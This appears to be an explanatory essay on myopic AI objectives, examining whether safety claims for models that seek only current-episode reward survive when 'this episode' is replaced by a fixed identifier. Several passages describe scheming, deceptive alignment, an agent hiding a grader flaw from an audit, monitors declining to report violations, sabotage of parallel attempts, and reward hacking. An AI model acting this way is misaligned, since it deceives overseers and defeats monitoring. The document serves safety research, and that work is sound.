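# Myopic and episode-bounded AI objectives restated with fixed episode identifiers

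## Myopic goals and two ways of naming an episode

A myopic AI system pursues only outcomes within a short, bounded stretch of its own activity, such as one conversation or one working day. The idea interests people who work on AI safety because several of the dangers they fear most require a system to give up something now for a later benefit. For instance, a system might behave well during testing so that it can misbehave after release. A system that doesn't pursue later benefits has no reason to do this.

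An instruction to a myopic AI system can identify an episode in two ways. "Maximize reward in this episode" refers to whichever episode the agent is in, so its target changes between Monday's episode and Tuesday's. "Maximize reward in episode 17" always refers to the same episode. The two instructions have the same target for an agent in episode 17, but different targets for an agent in any other episode. They also differ in what the agent must know to follow them.

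### Reward, episodes and myopic agents

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make behaviour that earned high reward more likely. An episode is a bounded stretch of the system's activity whose actions share one reward. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, gives a game of chess and a chatbot's exchange with one user as typical cases. Berglund (2023), in *Non-myopia stories*, uses an imaginary stamp collector, an AI rewarded at the end of each day for the stamps it gathered that day.

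From here on, a myopic agent is one that cares only about the reward of a single episode. That is, it chooses the actions it expects to raise that reward, and differences in any other episode's reward never affect its choice. Some writers define myopia more narrowly. Demski (2019), in *Defining Myopia*, calls a system "absolutely" myopic if it aims each output only at the next reward. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an agent that cares only about the return credited to its current action.

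Demski also describes such goals using weights, where w(n, i) is the weight that an agent's nth decision gives to its ith reward. For episodic myopia, w(n, i) = 1 when decision n and reward i fall in the same episode, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary long-term objective, such as the total of all rewards, uses the same list of weights for every decision, but the episodic weights depend on n. If each episode lasts a day, Tuesday's reward gets no weight in Monday's decisions and full weight in Tuesday's. The word "this" in the instruction creates this dependence, and Demski suggests calling any objective that has it myopic. Such an objective is not time-consistent, meaning that an agent which follows it will rank the same plans differently on different days even if it has learned nothing new.

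Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition and hold that the training might produce the cognition but does not guarantee it. In Carlsmith's example, a developer trains a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The training algorithm never responds to anything that happens after the ten minutes are up, yet the model may learn to want as many gold coins as possible over all time, since that goal could earn just as much reward during training.

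Developers can also be wrong about what their training encourages. They may call a day an "episode" while the algorithm trains the model to look further ahead. Carlsmith reports experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) on dilemmas in which an agent can take a little reward for itself or leave more for its successor. Agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more probable, learned to take the reward. Some agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, learned to forgo it most of the time, although the algorithm was meant to ignore later episodes. The discussion below takes the agent's myopic goal as given, however the agent acquired it.

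### The button game

Xu and Hubinger supply the running example, a game with one button. In each episode the agent either presses the button or refrains. Pressing adds 1 to this episode's reward and takes 10 from the next episode's. Let the game last 20 episodes, and write a(n) = 1 if the agent in episode n presses and a(n) = 0 if it refrains. The reward of episode n is then

R(n) = a(n) − 10 · a(n − 1),

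with a(0) = 0, since nobody plays before episode 1. Whatever the previous agent did, pressing raises R(n) by 1, so an agent that looks only at its causal influence on R(n) presses every time. If all 20 agents press, episode 1 ends with a reward of 1 and every later episode with −9, for a total of −170. If nobody presses, the total is 0. The best total anyone can reach is 1, when only the agent in episode 20 presses, because it has no successor to hurt.

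Xu and Hubinger want an agent that presses the button, which they use as a test. An agent that refrains for the sake of the next episode gives up reward now for more reward later. They see the same trade in deceptive alignment, where a system does what its developers want during training to preserve its own different goals. One reader of their post objected that it is strange for a training environment to include an act that changes the next episode's reward, since episodes normally don't affect one another. The reply was that the game breaks this independence on purpose. An agent's concern for other episodes can't be observed until some act can affect them.

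### What people claim for myopia

Woodruff and Mallen (2026), in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, compare an AI that seeks reward on its current episode with one that seeks it on a larger scale, for example for every copy that shares its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). They judge the on-episode kind easier to control. Their reasons, together with those of Xu and Hubinger and of Berglund, come to five claims about a myopic agent:

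- It makes no sacrifice now for later gain, so it has no motive to behave well today in order to get its way after training.
- It has no stake in its successors: the reward it cares about stays the same whether developers later retrain it, replace it or decline to deploy it.
- It has no common cause with other instances, because each instance wants reward for a different episode.
- It is willing to reveal itself, since it loses nothing it values if an honest test exposes its aims and developers withdraw it.
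- It has little time in which to do harm, as any seizure of power that serves its goal has to pay off before the episode ends.

All five concern an agent that pursues the reward of *this* episode, and a good deal hangs on that word.

### Why "this" is not short for "17"

Philosophers call words such as "this", "I" and "now" indexicals because what they refer to depends on who uses them, when and where. An indexical goal is a goal stated with such a word. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, argued that an indexical can't be replaced with a non-indexical term when the aim is to explain what someone does. If he is right, "this episode" can't be replaced with "episode 17" in such an explanation, even when everybody knows which episode is running.

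Perry's best-known example is his own experience of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper whose torn sack was making the mess, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess". Replacing "I" with a name doesn't work, because the belief that John Perry is making a mess would send him to his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains the indexical again.

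The same is true of times. A professor wants to be punctual for a department meeting and knows that it begins at noon, but at noon he is still sitting in his office. Then he gets up because he has come to believe that the meeting starts *now*, although he has learned nothing new about the schedule. Perry calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and when it is "locating beliefs". He imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook. They could agree on which of its sentences are true and still disagree about where they are.

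Perry's remedy is to separate what people believe from the state they are in. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" share a state that leads each of them to look in a cart, though each has a belief about a different person. Twenty copies of an AI model, each told to maximize reward in "this" episode, would be in much the same position, because they would share an instruction but each would aim at reward in a different episode.

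Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, where a world is a complete way for things to be. He imagines two gods who know exactly which world they inhabit, and so know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Since they already know every true proposition, the knowledge they lack must be of another kind. Lewis concludes that a believer ascribes a property to himself, such as the property of living on the tallest mountain. He calls such attitudes *de se* (about oneself) and calls an attitude *de dicto* when a proposition is enough to express it.

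Lewis then extends the point to moments and to desires, and both extensions bear on episodes. An insomniac knows that he spends the night of 13–14 February 1978 lying awake, but still wonders what time it is. On Lewis's account, the man's momentary stage at 3:49 a.m. can locate the whole man in history but fails to locate itself. Similarly, an AI system could know that the button game runs for 20 episodes, and even what happens in each, without knowing which episode it is in. This is called self-locating uncertainty.

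Suppose that the two gods want their world to be exactly as it is. If one of them also wanted to be the god on the tallest mountain, this further desire would not be for another proposition to be true. The wish that episode 17 have a high reward is *de dicto*, because it is fulfilled or not for a world as a whole, whereas the wish that *my* episode have a high reward is *de se*.

Rewriting "this episode" as "episode 17" removes the indexical from the goal but leaves it in the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent in the button game wants R(17) to be high and knows the rules. If it believes "this is episode 17", it presses, because pressing adds 1 to R(17). If it believes "this is episode 16", it refrains, because pressing would lower R(17) by 10. In the other 18 episodes, the button has no effect on R(17). The goal and the rules do not determine which of these cases the agent is in. Until it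 has a view on that, it cannot decide whether to press, like the professor who knows the whole timetable but stays in his office.

Some philosophers deny that indexicals raise a special problem. They regard the sugar trail as another case of a person knowing a thing under one description and failing to recognise it under another. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, defends his earlier claim that indexicals are essential. Someone writing an objective need not settle this dispute, because on either view an agent that cannot connect "17" with its current episode cannot tell which act its goal requires.

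### Choosing against a copy

An agent also needs a decision theory, a rule for comparing the acts open to it. Rival theories agree in simple settings, but they can rank acts differently when other agents reason in the same way as the chooser. Successive episodes of one AI model may well contain such near-identical reasoners.

The standard test is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which an agent and her twin, who both know that they reason alike, sit in separate rooms without contact. Each must cooperate or defect. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing.

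According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. Her choice doesn't influence her twin's, and defecting gets her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Learning that she had cooperated would be good news, because it would mean her twin had cooperated too, so she cooperates. The twin need not be a perfect copy. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), it seems prudent to cooperate even with an opponent who matches one's choice only 90% of the time. With the payoffs above, an EDT agent would then expect $900,000 if she cooperates and $101,000 if she defects. Defecting has the higher expected payoff only once the match rate drops to about 50%.

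Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, has her choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs. She cooperates because the same reasoning is going on in both rooms, and if it ends in "cooperate", both twins cooperate and each gets the million.

EDT and FDT agree here on different grounds, and MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, state the difference exactly. Write U for utility, D for the act and Obs for what the agent has observed. The three theories pick the option that maximizes, respectively:

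- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]
- FDT: E[U | do(rule = r)]

The "do" stands for setting something from outside. When CDT sets the act, it removes the link between the act and the disposition behind it, so the act carries no information about the twin. FDT instead sets the agent's whole decision rule, and it treats the twin's rule as a logical consequence of the agent's because both come from the same source code.

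FDT's formula does not condition on observations, and neither does updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai (2009) set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A UDT agent chooses a policy, which specifies what to do given each possible observation. She picks the policy that is best according to the beliefs she held before observing anything. She cooperates with a copy of herself because a policy of cooperating has a better outcome than a policy of defecting when both of them follow it.

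FDT and UDT agents can choose differently from EDT agents once they have observed something. MacDermott and colleagues describe two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1,000,000 if and only if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the thousand behind. When they see the million, CDT and EDT agents take both boxes. FDT and UDT agents leave the thousand, because agents with that policy are more likely to find the million there. Reading a label that says "episode 17" is also an observation, so how an agent treats observations matters for any goal that identifies an episode by number.

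Decision theorists still disagree about which theory is correct. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* acknowledges that many of them consider it rational to defect against a perfect copy, but argues that nobody should write CDT into an agent that will face its own copy. A designer can leave that dispute open and ask what an agent that follows a given theory will do. In the button game, the agents of neighbouring episodes may be nearly identical, so agents with the same myopic goal may treat the button differently if they follow different decision theories.

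Someone first has to write the fixed version of the objective, which includes deciding whether each agent gets the number of its own episode or all of them get the same number. They then have to check whether each of the five claims made for the agent that serves "this episode" also holds for the agent that serves an episode identified by number.

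## Writing the objective with a fixed identifier

Let R_k be the reward of episode k, and let U_k be the utility of the agent that runs in episode k, meaning the quantity it tries to make as large as possible. The original wording and the two ways of putting a number in place of "this episode" give three objectives:

- Indexical goal: every agent reads "maximize reward in this episode", and U_k = R_k.
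- Own-number goal: the agent launched in episode k reads "maximize reward in episode k", with the numeral filled in, and U_k = R_k.
- Shared-number goal: every agent reads "maximize reward in episode 17", and U_k = R_17 for every k.

The indexical goal and the own-number goal have the same formula, but k comes from different places. With an own-number goal, the software that launches the episode writes the numeral into the instruction. With an indexical goal, the agent has to supply k from its beliefs about where it is. If the same trained weights run in every episode, the own-number goal can't be fixed in the weights because its numeral keeps changing, so it has to come from the prompt or some other input. The wording of the other two goals never changes, so training could in principle produce either of them.

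The shared-number goal assigns Demski's weights as 1 for a reward in episode 17 and 0 for a reward in any other episode, regardless of when the decision is made. Because these weights never change, the goal is time-consistent and, by Demski's criterion, not myopic at all, even though it concerns the reward of only one episode.

### The missing index

Reinforcement learning has a notation for numbered episodes, but practitioners usually omit the number. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's textbook, explains that the reward at step t of episode i should strictly be written R_t,i. The textbook then drops the i because its statements nearly always concern one particular episode or hold for all of them. Omitting the index causes no problems when each episode begins independently of how the last one ended. The button game needs the index because pressing in episode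 16 changes R_17.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, keep it. They define a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which in plain English maximizes the reward of its current episode. Each episode has m steps, and at step j of episode i the agent values a policy by

V = E[ r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1) | history so far ],

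where r(i, j) is the reward at that step. The sum stops at the last step of episode i. The agent's history includes every earlier episode, so it can calculate i by counting: after N completed steps, i is N divided by m, rounded down (BoMAI's episodes start from 0). For an agent with such a record, "this episode" and "episode i" come to the same thing. A chatbot that starts each conversation with an empty memory can't count in this way, and for it the two wordings can come apart.

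The set-up in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) resembles the own-number goal. Before each episode k, the agent receives a starting state and a reward function for that episode, which the paper also writes R_k. In the paper, R_k is a rule for scoring actions in given states, whereas here it is the reward that episode k actually earns, so twenty agents can share a scoring rule and still each have a different goal.

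The same paper points out that an old goal can affect a later episode. UCBVI, a learning algorithm, caps its value estimates at those from the previous episode, which it calculated under earlier goals. So if an agent learns across episodes, changing the numeral in its instruction may not remove all influence of the old goal.

### When the three goals rank actions alike

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) use a distinction from linguistics to separate how a goal is written from what it means, which helps when comparing objectives with different wordings. On their account, two utility functions mean the same thing when they give the same preference ordering. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes the numbers but not the goal.

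The table applies this test to three episodes of the button game. It assumes that each agent knows which episode it is in and considers only what its own act causes.

| Agent's episode | Effect of pressing | Indexical goal | Own-number goal | Shared-number goal (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | R_16 rises by 1, R_17 falls by 10 | press | press | refrain |
| 17 | R_17 rises by 1, R_18 falls by 10 | press | press | press |
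| 18 | R_18 rises by 1, R_19 falls by 10 | press | press | no preference |

In episode 17, all three goals refer to R_17, so they rank every action the same way. In episode 16, pressing the button is worth +1 under the indexical and own-number goals but −10 under the shared-number goal. The shared-number goal therefore multiplies the value of pressing by −10, which reverses the ranking of pressing and not pressing. In episode 18, R_17 is already settled, so the multiplier is 0 and the shared-number goal ranks the two options equally.

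A developer who tests the shared-number goal only in episode 17 will therefore see nothing unusual. In 18 of the 20 episodes, though, what the agent does depends on how it breaks ties. Cohen and colleagues let BoMAI break them arbitrarily, while *What Information Buys in Active Inference* considers agents that follow a fixed rule when every action on the last step has the same reward. With a shared-number goal, the author has to take the tie-breaking rule as seriously as the goal, since it decides most of the behaviour. (Outside so sparse a game, agents in earlier episodes would usually find some way to affect R_17.)

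The own-number goal matches the indexical one in every row, but only if the launcher supplies the right number. Suppose a counting error gives the agent in episode 17 the instruction "maximize reward in episode 18". If the agent uses that label to work out which episode it is in, it believes it is in episode 18 and presses, as an agent with the correct label would. If it learns from a clock or a log that it is in episode 17, it refrains because pressing would take 10 from R_18, so the better information leads it to act for its successor. The number serves both as the agent's target and as information about which episode it is in, and it is safest to check the two uses separately.

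### What counts as one episode

An episode number is only as well defined as the episode's boundaries. Four consecutive rewards of 2, −1, 0 and 4 add up to 5 if they form one episode. If a developer draws a boundary after the second reward, they form two episodes with total rewards of 1 and 4, and an agent in the first episode no longer has any reason to care about the final reward of 4.

Carlsmith distinguishes two concepts of an episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game or a conversation, that developers call an episode and reward at its end. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can last at most those six months, because later events can't affect the updates, and it may be much shorter.

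Developers normally assign serial numbers to intuitive episodes, because those are the episodes they log. The incentives from training can extend beyond an intuitive episode, as they did for the Q-learning agents that learned to leave reward for their successors. Carlsmith explains the mechanism with a choice between taking 1 point today and giving 10 to tomorrow's agent. After a generous day, the agent gets 10 points if it gives and 11 if it takes. After a selfish day, it gets 0 or 1, so taking always earns 1 more point that day. But Q-learning uses the average reward that has followed each action so far. An agent that is usually generous often starts the day with 10 points from the day before, and those points count toward the average for giving.

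An agent trained in that way might be instructed to "maximize R_17" even though its training has pushed it to care about R_18 as well. Selection among whole agents can have a similar effect. Carlsmith imagines a developer who trains 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. If agents could give up points in early games to do better in the last, this selection would favour those that did, however the games were numbered. Carlsmith recommends looking closely at the training process and running experiments before assuming that the two kinds of episode coincide.

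The incentivized episode is a stretch of calendar time, but Carlsmith suggests that the natural units of time for a model could be steps in a simulated environment, tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) or the computations it can make before answering. These units don't correspond to fixed amounts of calendar time, because training can pause and restart, a simulation can run at different speeds, and a user may take days to reply. A model that has learned to finish its work within 100 clicks and keystrokes has learned a limit, but it isn't obvious how many hours or days that limit would correspond to. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes a model's goals more likely to extend beyond the episode.

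Current training practice uses both sorts of unit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes episodes with a fixed number of steps, episodes that end when the agent signals completion, and episodes that end when the agent uses up a budget of tokens, calls to other software or time. It also describes a method that starts with short episodes and lengthens them as the agent improves. "Episode 17" may therefore refer to a period whose length nobody knows when it begins. If the agent signals completion, it also has some control over which of its later actions belong to the episode.

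In the January 2026 Redwood Research essay on fitness-seekers, Alex Mallen defines an episode without reference to time, as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. One transcript, the record of one continuous exchange or piece of work, can contain several episodes. An episode can also span several transcripts if the work in them jointly determines one reward.

This is the most useful definition for someone writing an identifier. It contains an indexical of its own, in "the current action", but that is easy to remove. If every action contributes to exactly one reward, the author can group the actions by reward and number the groups.

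The grouping is less clear when rewards arrive at several points. Basic policy-gradient training credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so an early action gets credit for rewards r_1 and r_2, while a later one gets credit only for r_2. Mallen therefore uses "reward on the episode" only for training with a single reward at the end, which is standard for language models. An author can still define R_k as the sum r_1 + r_2, as the textbook and BoMAI do. Since r_1 is already fixed when the agent takes the later action, maximizing the sum favours the same choice as maximizing r_2.

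### Choosing an identifier

Serial numbers are short and ordered. An agent that knows it is in episode 16 also knows that episode 17 comes next, and it needs to know this for a shared-number goal to guide it. But a serial number is unique only within one count, so two training runs, or two machines that count separately, will each have an episode 17.

A calendar window, such as "reward received on 5 December 2026", needs no counter, and anyone with a clock can check it. It works well for the stamp collector that receives its reward at the end of each day, but poorly for a chatbot, because hundreds of conversations can take place in the same window and a conversation resumed after the weekend spans several. Carlsmith's contrast between calendar time and model time also applies, since a model that measures its work in tokens may not be able to detect when the window closes.

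A run ID is a string that the launcher generates at random when the episode begins. If it is long enough, two episodes will practically never have the same one. Random strings have no order, so the agent can't use them to tell which episode came before or comes next. This doesn't matter for an own-number goal, and may even help, because the agent has less information for working out how its actions affect neighbouring episodes. For a shared-number goal, the author would have to choose the string before the episode existed and make sure that the right episode later received it.

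The author can also identify the episode by its starting state, as in "the episode that begins with this prompt and these files". An agent can check this description against what it sees, without trusting a counter. But many episodes fit the same description, because in the textbook's account an episode ends with a reset to a standard starting state or to one drawn at random from a standard set. Adding the launch time or a run ID makes the description unique, but then the agent can no longer verify all of it from what it sees.

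The model's own name is a poor identifier for the same reason. "The reward of the assistant" would cover every instance that shares the model's weights. According to *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, models may begin reinforcement learning with a tendency to pursue reward for all of those instances, partly because the text they learned from refers to an AI in the singular, by its model name.

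The safest choice is probably to identify the reward and let it determine the episode. An instruction could read "Maximize the score that the grader records for attempt 7f3a-02". The episode then consists of whatever actions that score evaluates, as in Mallen's definition. These actions can span any number of transcripts and take any amount of time, provided that the grader gives one score per attempt and never reuses the identifier.

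### How an identifier fails

Restarting a training run can give two episodes the same number. Suppose a run crashes after episode 17 and the developers restart it from an earlier save, with the counter set back to 10. The run then reaches a second episode 17. If R_17 means the total of the two rewards, the agent in the original episode has a stake in an episode that takes place after the crash. If the log keeps only the latest entry, the original agent has been told to maximize a reward that another agent earns. Either way, the identifier wrongly links the goals of two agents that training rewards separately. Developers can prevent this by including the run and the attempt in the identifier.

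A pause can cause the opposite error. Suppose training stops halfway through a long task and the launcher issues a new number when work resumes, so that one episode becomes episodes 17 and 18. The agent is then told to maximize episode 17's reward in the first half and episode 18's in the second. If the task gives a single reward at the end, it is recorded under 18, and the reward the agent was told to maximize in the first half never comes. The launcher should issue a new number only for a new attempt, not when an old one resumes.

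Language models are routinely trained on parallel attempts at the same prompt. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If the developers number the prompts but not the attempts, every attempt at prompt 17 has the goal "maximize R_17". If R_17 is the sum of the attempts' scores, each agent would gain as much from raising another attempt's score as from raising its own, even though the agents are meant to work separately.

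The mistake has a different effect if R_17 is the sum of the scores relative to their average. The average is 0.5, so the relative scores are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, which sum to 0. The sum would be 0 whatever the agents did, so an agent trying to maximize it would have no preference between any two actions. Using a separate number for each attempt gives each agent a definite goal, but Mallen notes that this also carries a danger. An attempt's relative score rises when the others do worse, so this kind of training could favour an agent that sabotages them if it found a way.

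Some transcripts contain two parts with separate rewards, which makes the parts different episodes by Mallen's definition. Mallen's examples are an AI that developers train to check its own work for mistakes and one that they train to confess when it has gained reward by cheating. Giving the whole transcript one number wrongly combines the goals of doing the work and checking it. Suppose that number is 17 and R_17 is the sum of both rewards. If planting a mistake lowers the reward for the work by 1 and finding it raises the reward for the check by 3, an agent that maximizes R_17 will plant one. If the work and the check have separate numbers, the agent doing the work gains nothing by planting a mistake.

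Transcript numbers can also wrongly divide a reward that several transcripts share. If three agents write parts of one program, each in its own transcript, and a test gives the finished program a single score, identifying rewards by transcript number implies three rewards when there is only one. An agent told to maximize the reward of transcript 17 then has to guess whether that means the joint score, a share of it, or nothing.

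A deployed system may not receive any reward. Its launcher can still number its episodes, so the agent might read "maximize reward in episode 90,412" when no grader will ever score that episode. Mallen considers it ambiguous what an AI that seeks reward on the current episode would do in this position. "This episode" still refers to a stretch of activity, even if that stretch earns nothing. Replacing the phrase with a number doesn't help, because the episode still has no reward to maximize.

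The agent might find a substitute for the missing reward. OpenAI's alignment blog lists a monitor that watches a deployed model among the graders that a reward-seeking model might try to satisfy. If one monitor gives a single rating to a whole day's conversations, every agent that adopts this rating as its "reward" has the same goal, even though their different episode numbers were meant to keep their goals separate. The problem is worse if an agent treats the whole deployment as a single episode. Mallen argues that seizing power then becomes a much more plausible way to get a high reward than in a short task.

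An agent might also act on a reward that it imagines. Mallen describes AIs that act as if they are in training, however strong the evidence against it, by imagining the most likely way they still could be. In an online comment, Alex Meinke suggests a gentler version, in which the model acts on what a good reward model would reward in its situation if one existed. Such a model might behave well. But in both cases, the AI's goal depends on its guess about an absent grader instead of on the identifier. Two instances that guess differently would have different goals, even if the objective's author meant them to work on the same episode.

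The shared-number goal avoids the gap because episode 17 did have a reward. A deployed agent with that goal has a definite target, but the target lies in the past, so the agent has no preference between any of its actions unless someone can still change the record. An own-number goal needs a clause for when no score exists under its identifier. Treating the reward as 0 in that case makes all actions equally good, so the tie-breaking rule determines what the agent does. A more useful clause would specify what the agent should do instead, such as carry out the user's request within the conversation and look for no other source of reward.

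## Checking the safety properties claimed for myopia

To isolate the effect of the wording, suppose every agent knows which episode it is in and follows CDT, so it compares acts only by what they cause. Suppose also that each number belongs to exactly one episode and that every agent with an own-number goal has received the right number.

Under these assumptions, the indexical and own-number agents rank acts in the same order, so a safety claim that is true of one is true of the other, with a small exception for tests that offer the agent a reward. For an agent with the shared-number goal, whether a safety claim is true depends on whether the agent runs before, during or after episode 17.

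### Giving up reward now for later gain

The first claim rests on Xu and Hubinger's view, in *Open Problems with Myopia*, that a deceiver gives up reward now for reward later, which a myopic agent never does. The claim is true of indexical and own-number agents, but false of a shared-number agent in any earlier episode from which it can affect episode 17.

In the button game, the only such episode is 16, where the shared-number agent refrains. It needs no special theory of cooperation, because refraining directly causes a higher R_17. The agent in episode 17 then presses, so R_17 ends at 1, compared with −9 for indexical agents. The total over all 20 episodes is −9 if the 18 indifferent agents refrain and −161 if they press.

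If shared-number agents press whenever their options tie, they press, and so pass Xu and Hubinger's test, in 19 out of 20 episodes. A developer who samples a few episodes would probably miss the one in which the agent does not press.

The button lets only one agent help episode 17, but an investment game gives all 16 earlier agents the chance. Each of the 20 episodes earns a reward of 1 if its agent simply does its work. In episodes 1 to 16, the agent can also give up 0.2 of its own episode's reward to add 0.5 to R_17. An indexical or own-number agent declines, because investing would lower the only reward it values. A shared-number agent values only R_17, so it invests whatever the other agents do. If all 16 invest, they raise R_17 from 1 to 9 and lower the earlier episodes' combined reward by 3.2, so the total over all 20 episodes rises from 20 to 24.8.

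The higher total does not show that the goal is safe. An agent that will give up 0.2 reward to raise R_17 by 0.5 will also give up 0.2 to pass a safety review in episode 10, if passing it leads to lighter supervision in episode 17. People hoped myopia would rule out this kind of good behaviour for the sake of a later gain.

This is easy to miss when checking the claim, because Xu and Hubinger distinguish the reward that training gives an agent from the utility the agent pursues. They conclude that agents which never sacrifice present utility for future utility have no incentive to deceive. A shared-number agent in episode 5 meets that condition because R_5 is not part of its utility, so it has nothing to sacrifice, yet it may still have a reason to deceive. The claim is informative only if one checks it against reward. Xu and Hubinger also warn that any sequence of actions fits some myopic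 utility function, so knowing that an agent is myopic never guarantees that it is safe.

### A stake in later models

The second claim is that a myopic agent doesn't care what developers do with the model afterwards. In *Why focus on schemers in particular?*, part of the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith explains why this matters by comparing models that seek reward on the current episode with "schemers", which perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer may weaken human control while AIs are still too weak to escape or take over, which he calls early undermining. For example, it could put security holes in a company's code for later use, or produce safety research that will fail in a way convenient for the schemer.

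A model that seeks only current reward gains nothing from a benefit that arrives after the episode. Carlsmith expects it to produce work that looks as good as possible to the people who score it, and he compares the result to software written to impress a supervisor who can't program. A schemer's work is more like software written to embezzle money from the company. A weak supervisor may fail to catch either, but the embezzling software is worse. Carlsmith also argues that a model that wants current reward has no reason to hide an ability when developers can easily check the result. For example, if they ask it to break into a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen, they can easily see whether the banana is there.

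Indexical and own-number agents fit this account. A shared-number agent in episodes 1 to 16 does have a stake in a later model, the one that runs in episode 17. But its own goal doesn't need to survive until then, because an agent with an indexical goal would also maximize R_17 if it ran in episode 17. So a shared-number agent in episode 12 has no objection to retraining that makes the model better at earning reward, or to developers replacing it with a more capable model.

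A shared-number agent objects to changes that would lower R_17. Suppose a flaw in the grader allows a score of 10 on a task where honest work earns 6, and the agent in episode 17 will also be able to find it. An indexical agent that discovers the flaw in episode 12 exploits it immediately, and the developers may notice the strange score and repair the grader. A shared-number agent leaves the flaw alone, because it would add 4 points to R_17 if it survives until then. If someone asks the agent in episode 12 to audit the grader, it has a reason to leave this flaw out of its report. This is early undermining, though the reason for it disappears once episode 17 has ended and its reward is final.

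### Allies in other episodes

Redwood Research's January 2026 essay helps in checking the claim that instances have no common cause. In it, Mallen calls actions "terminal allies" if they unconditionally work towards the same thing. If an agent seeks the reward of its episode, each of its actions is allied with every other action that shares that reward. An action has no other allies if the agent seeks only the return credited to its current action.

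Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), on AIs that want above all to do well in training and evaluations, says that one reward-seeking instance would readily report another if it gained reward by doing so. Carlsmith says the same of a model that learns of other AIs' takeover plans.

Developers could use this when they have a copy of a model monitor that model's work. A monitor that shares a long-term goal with the model has a reason to let an attack through, but one that wants only its own reward gains nothing from the attack's success and may lose reward for staying silent if the developers later check its verdict. Mallen also describes two ways this protection can fail. The monitor can't expect a reward for reporting an attack so subtle that the developers wouldn't recognise it even on careful inspection. The model might also talk the monitor into cooperating, for instance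 by promising it a reward later.

Own-number agents in different episodes have different goals, just as indexical agents do, so an own-number agent has the same allies as its indexical counterpart. The own-number wording has the practical advantage that anyone can see which instances share a goal by comparing the identifiers in their instructions.

The shared-number goal gives the instances in all episodes the same objective. Suppose each of the 20 episodes contains 50 actions. Only the 50 actions within an episode share an objective under the indexical goal, whereas all 1,000 are chosen to increase R_17 under the shared-number goal. The 850 actions in episodes 1 to 17 may be able to increase it.

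This undermines the monitoring scheme. Suppose a monitor in episode 9 checks work from episode 8. If the agent in episode 8 took a risk to do something forbidden, it probably expected this to raise R_17. The monitor has the same goal, so it won't report the violation even if staying silent lowers R_9. The goal gives a monitor in episode 19 no reason to hide or report a violation in episode 18. Its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties, so developers would have to train that behaviour separately.

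### Honest tests

The fourth claim is that a myopic agent will reveal its motives if it is rewarded for doing so. Carlsmith credits Karnofsky (2023) with the idea. Developers put the model in an episode where bad behaviour earns reward, make sure the model knows this, and watch what it does. They might give it control over the whole process that assigns its reward, or offer it reward for being dishonest or harmful and provide credible evidence that they will honour the offer.

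Carlsmith calls this an honest test and contrasts it with a trap, in which developers try to fool the model, for example by making it believe it has a chance to escape. A clever model may detect the deception in a trap, but an honest test involves none, since revealing its goal really is the model's best option.

Such tests work less well on schemers. Developers don't know what a schemer wants, so they don't know what to offer it. Even an attractive offer may be worth less to the schemer than the power it expects to gain later by staying hidden. A model that wants only the current episode's reward has no later gain to weigh against the offer. If it takes the reward, the developers learn both that it is misaligned and which incentives it responds to, which helps them predict and control it.

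In *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, Carlsmith suggests giving models opportunities to interfere with different parts of the reward process to see whether they take them. He also suggests an honest test for schemers, in which developers offer a model a secure environment with ample resources and freedom to pursue whatever it likes.

An indexical agent should respond to an honest test wherever it takes place, since the agent inside a test episode regards it as "this episode". For an own-number agent, the developers have to credit the reward to the identifier in its instruction. Suppose the instruction says "maximize the score recorded for attempt 7f3a-02", but the developers log the test as "test-3". The agent has no reason to want the reward they offer, so it may behave impeccably, and they may wrongly conclude that it isn't a reward seeker. They can avoid this by writing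 the test's identifier into the instruction.

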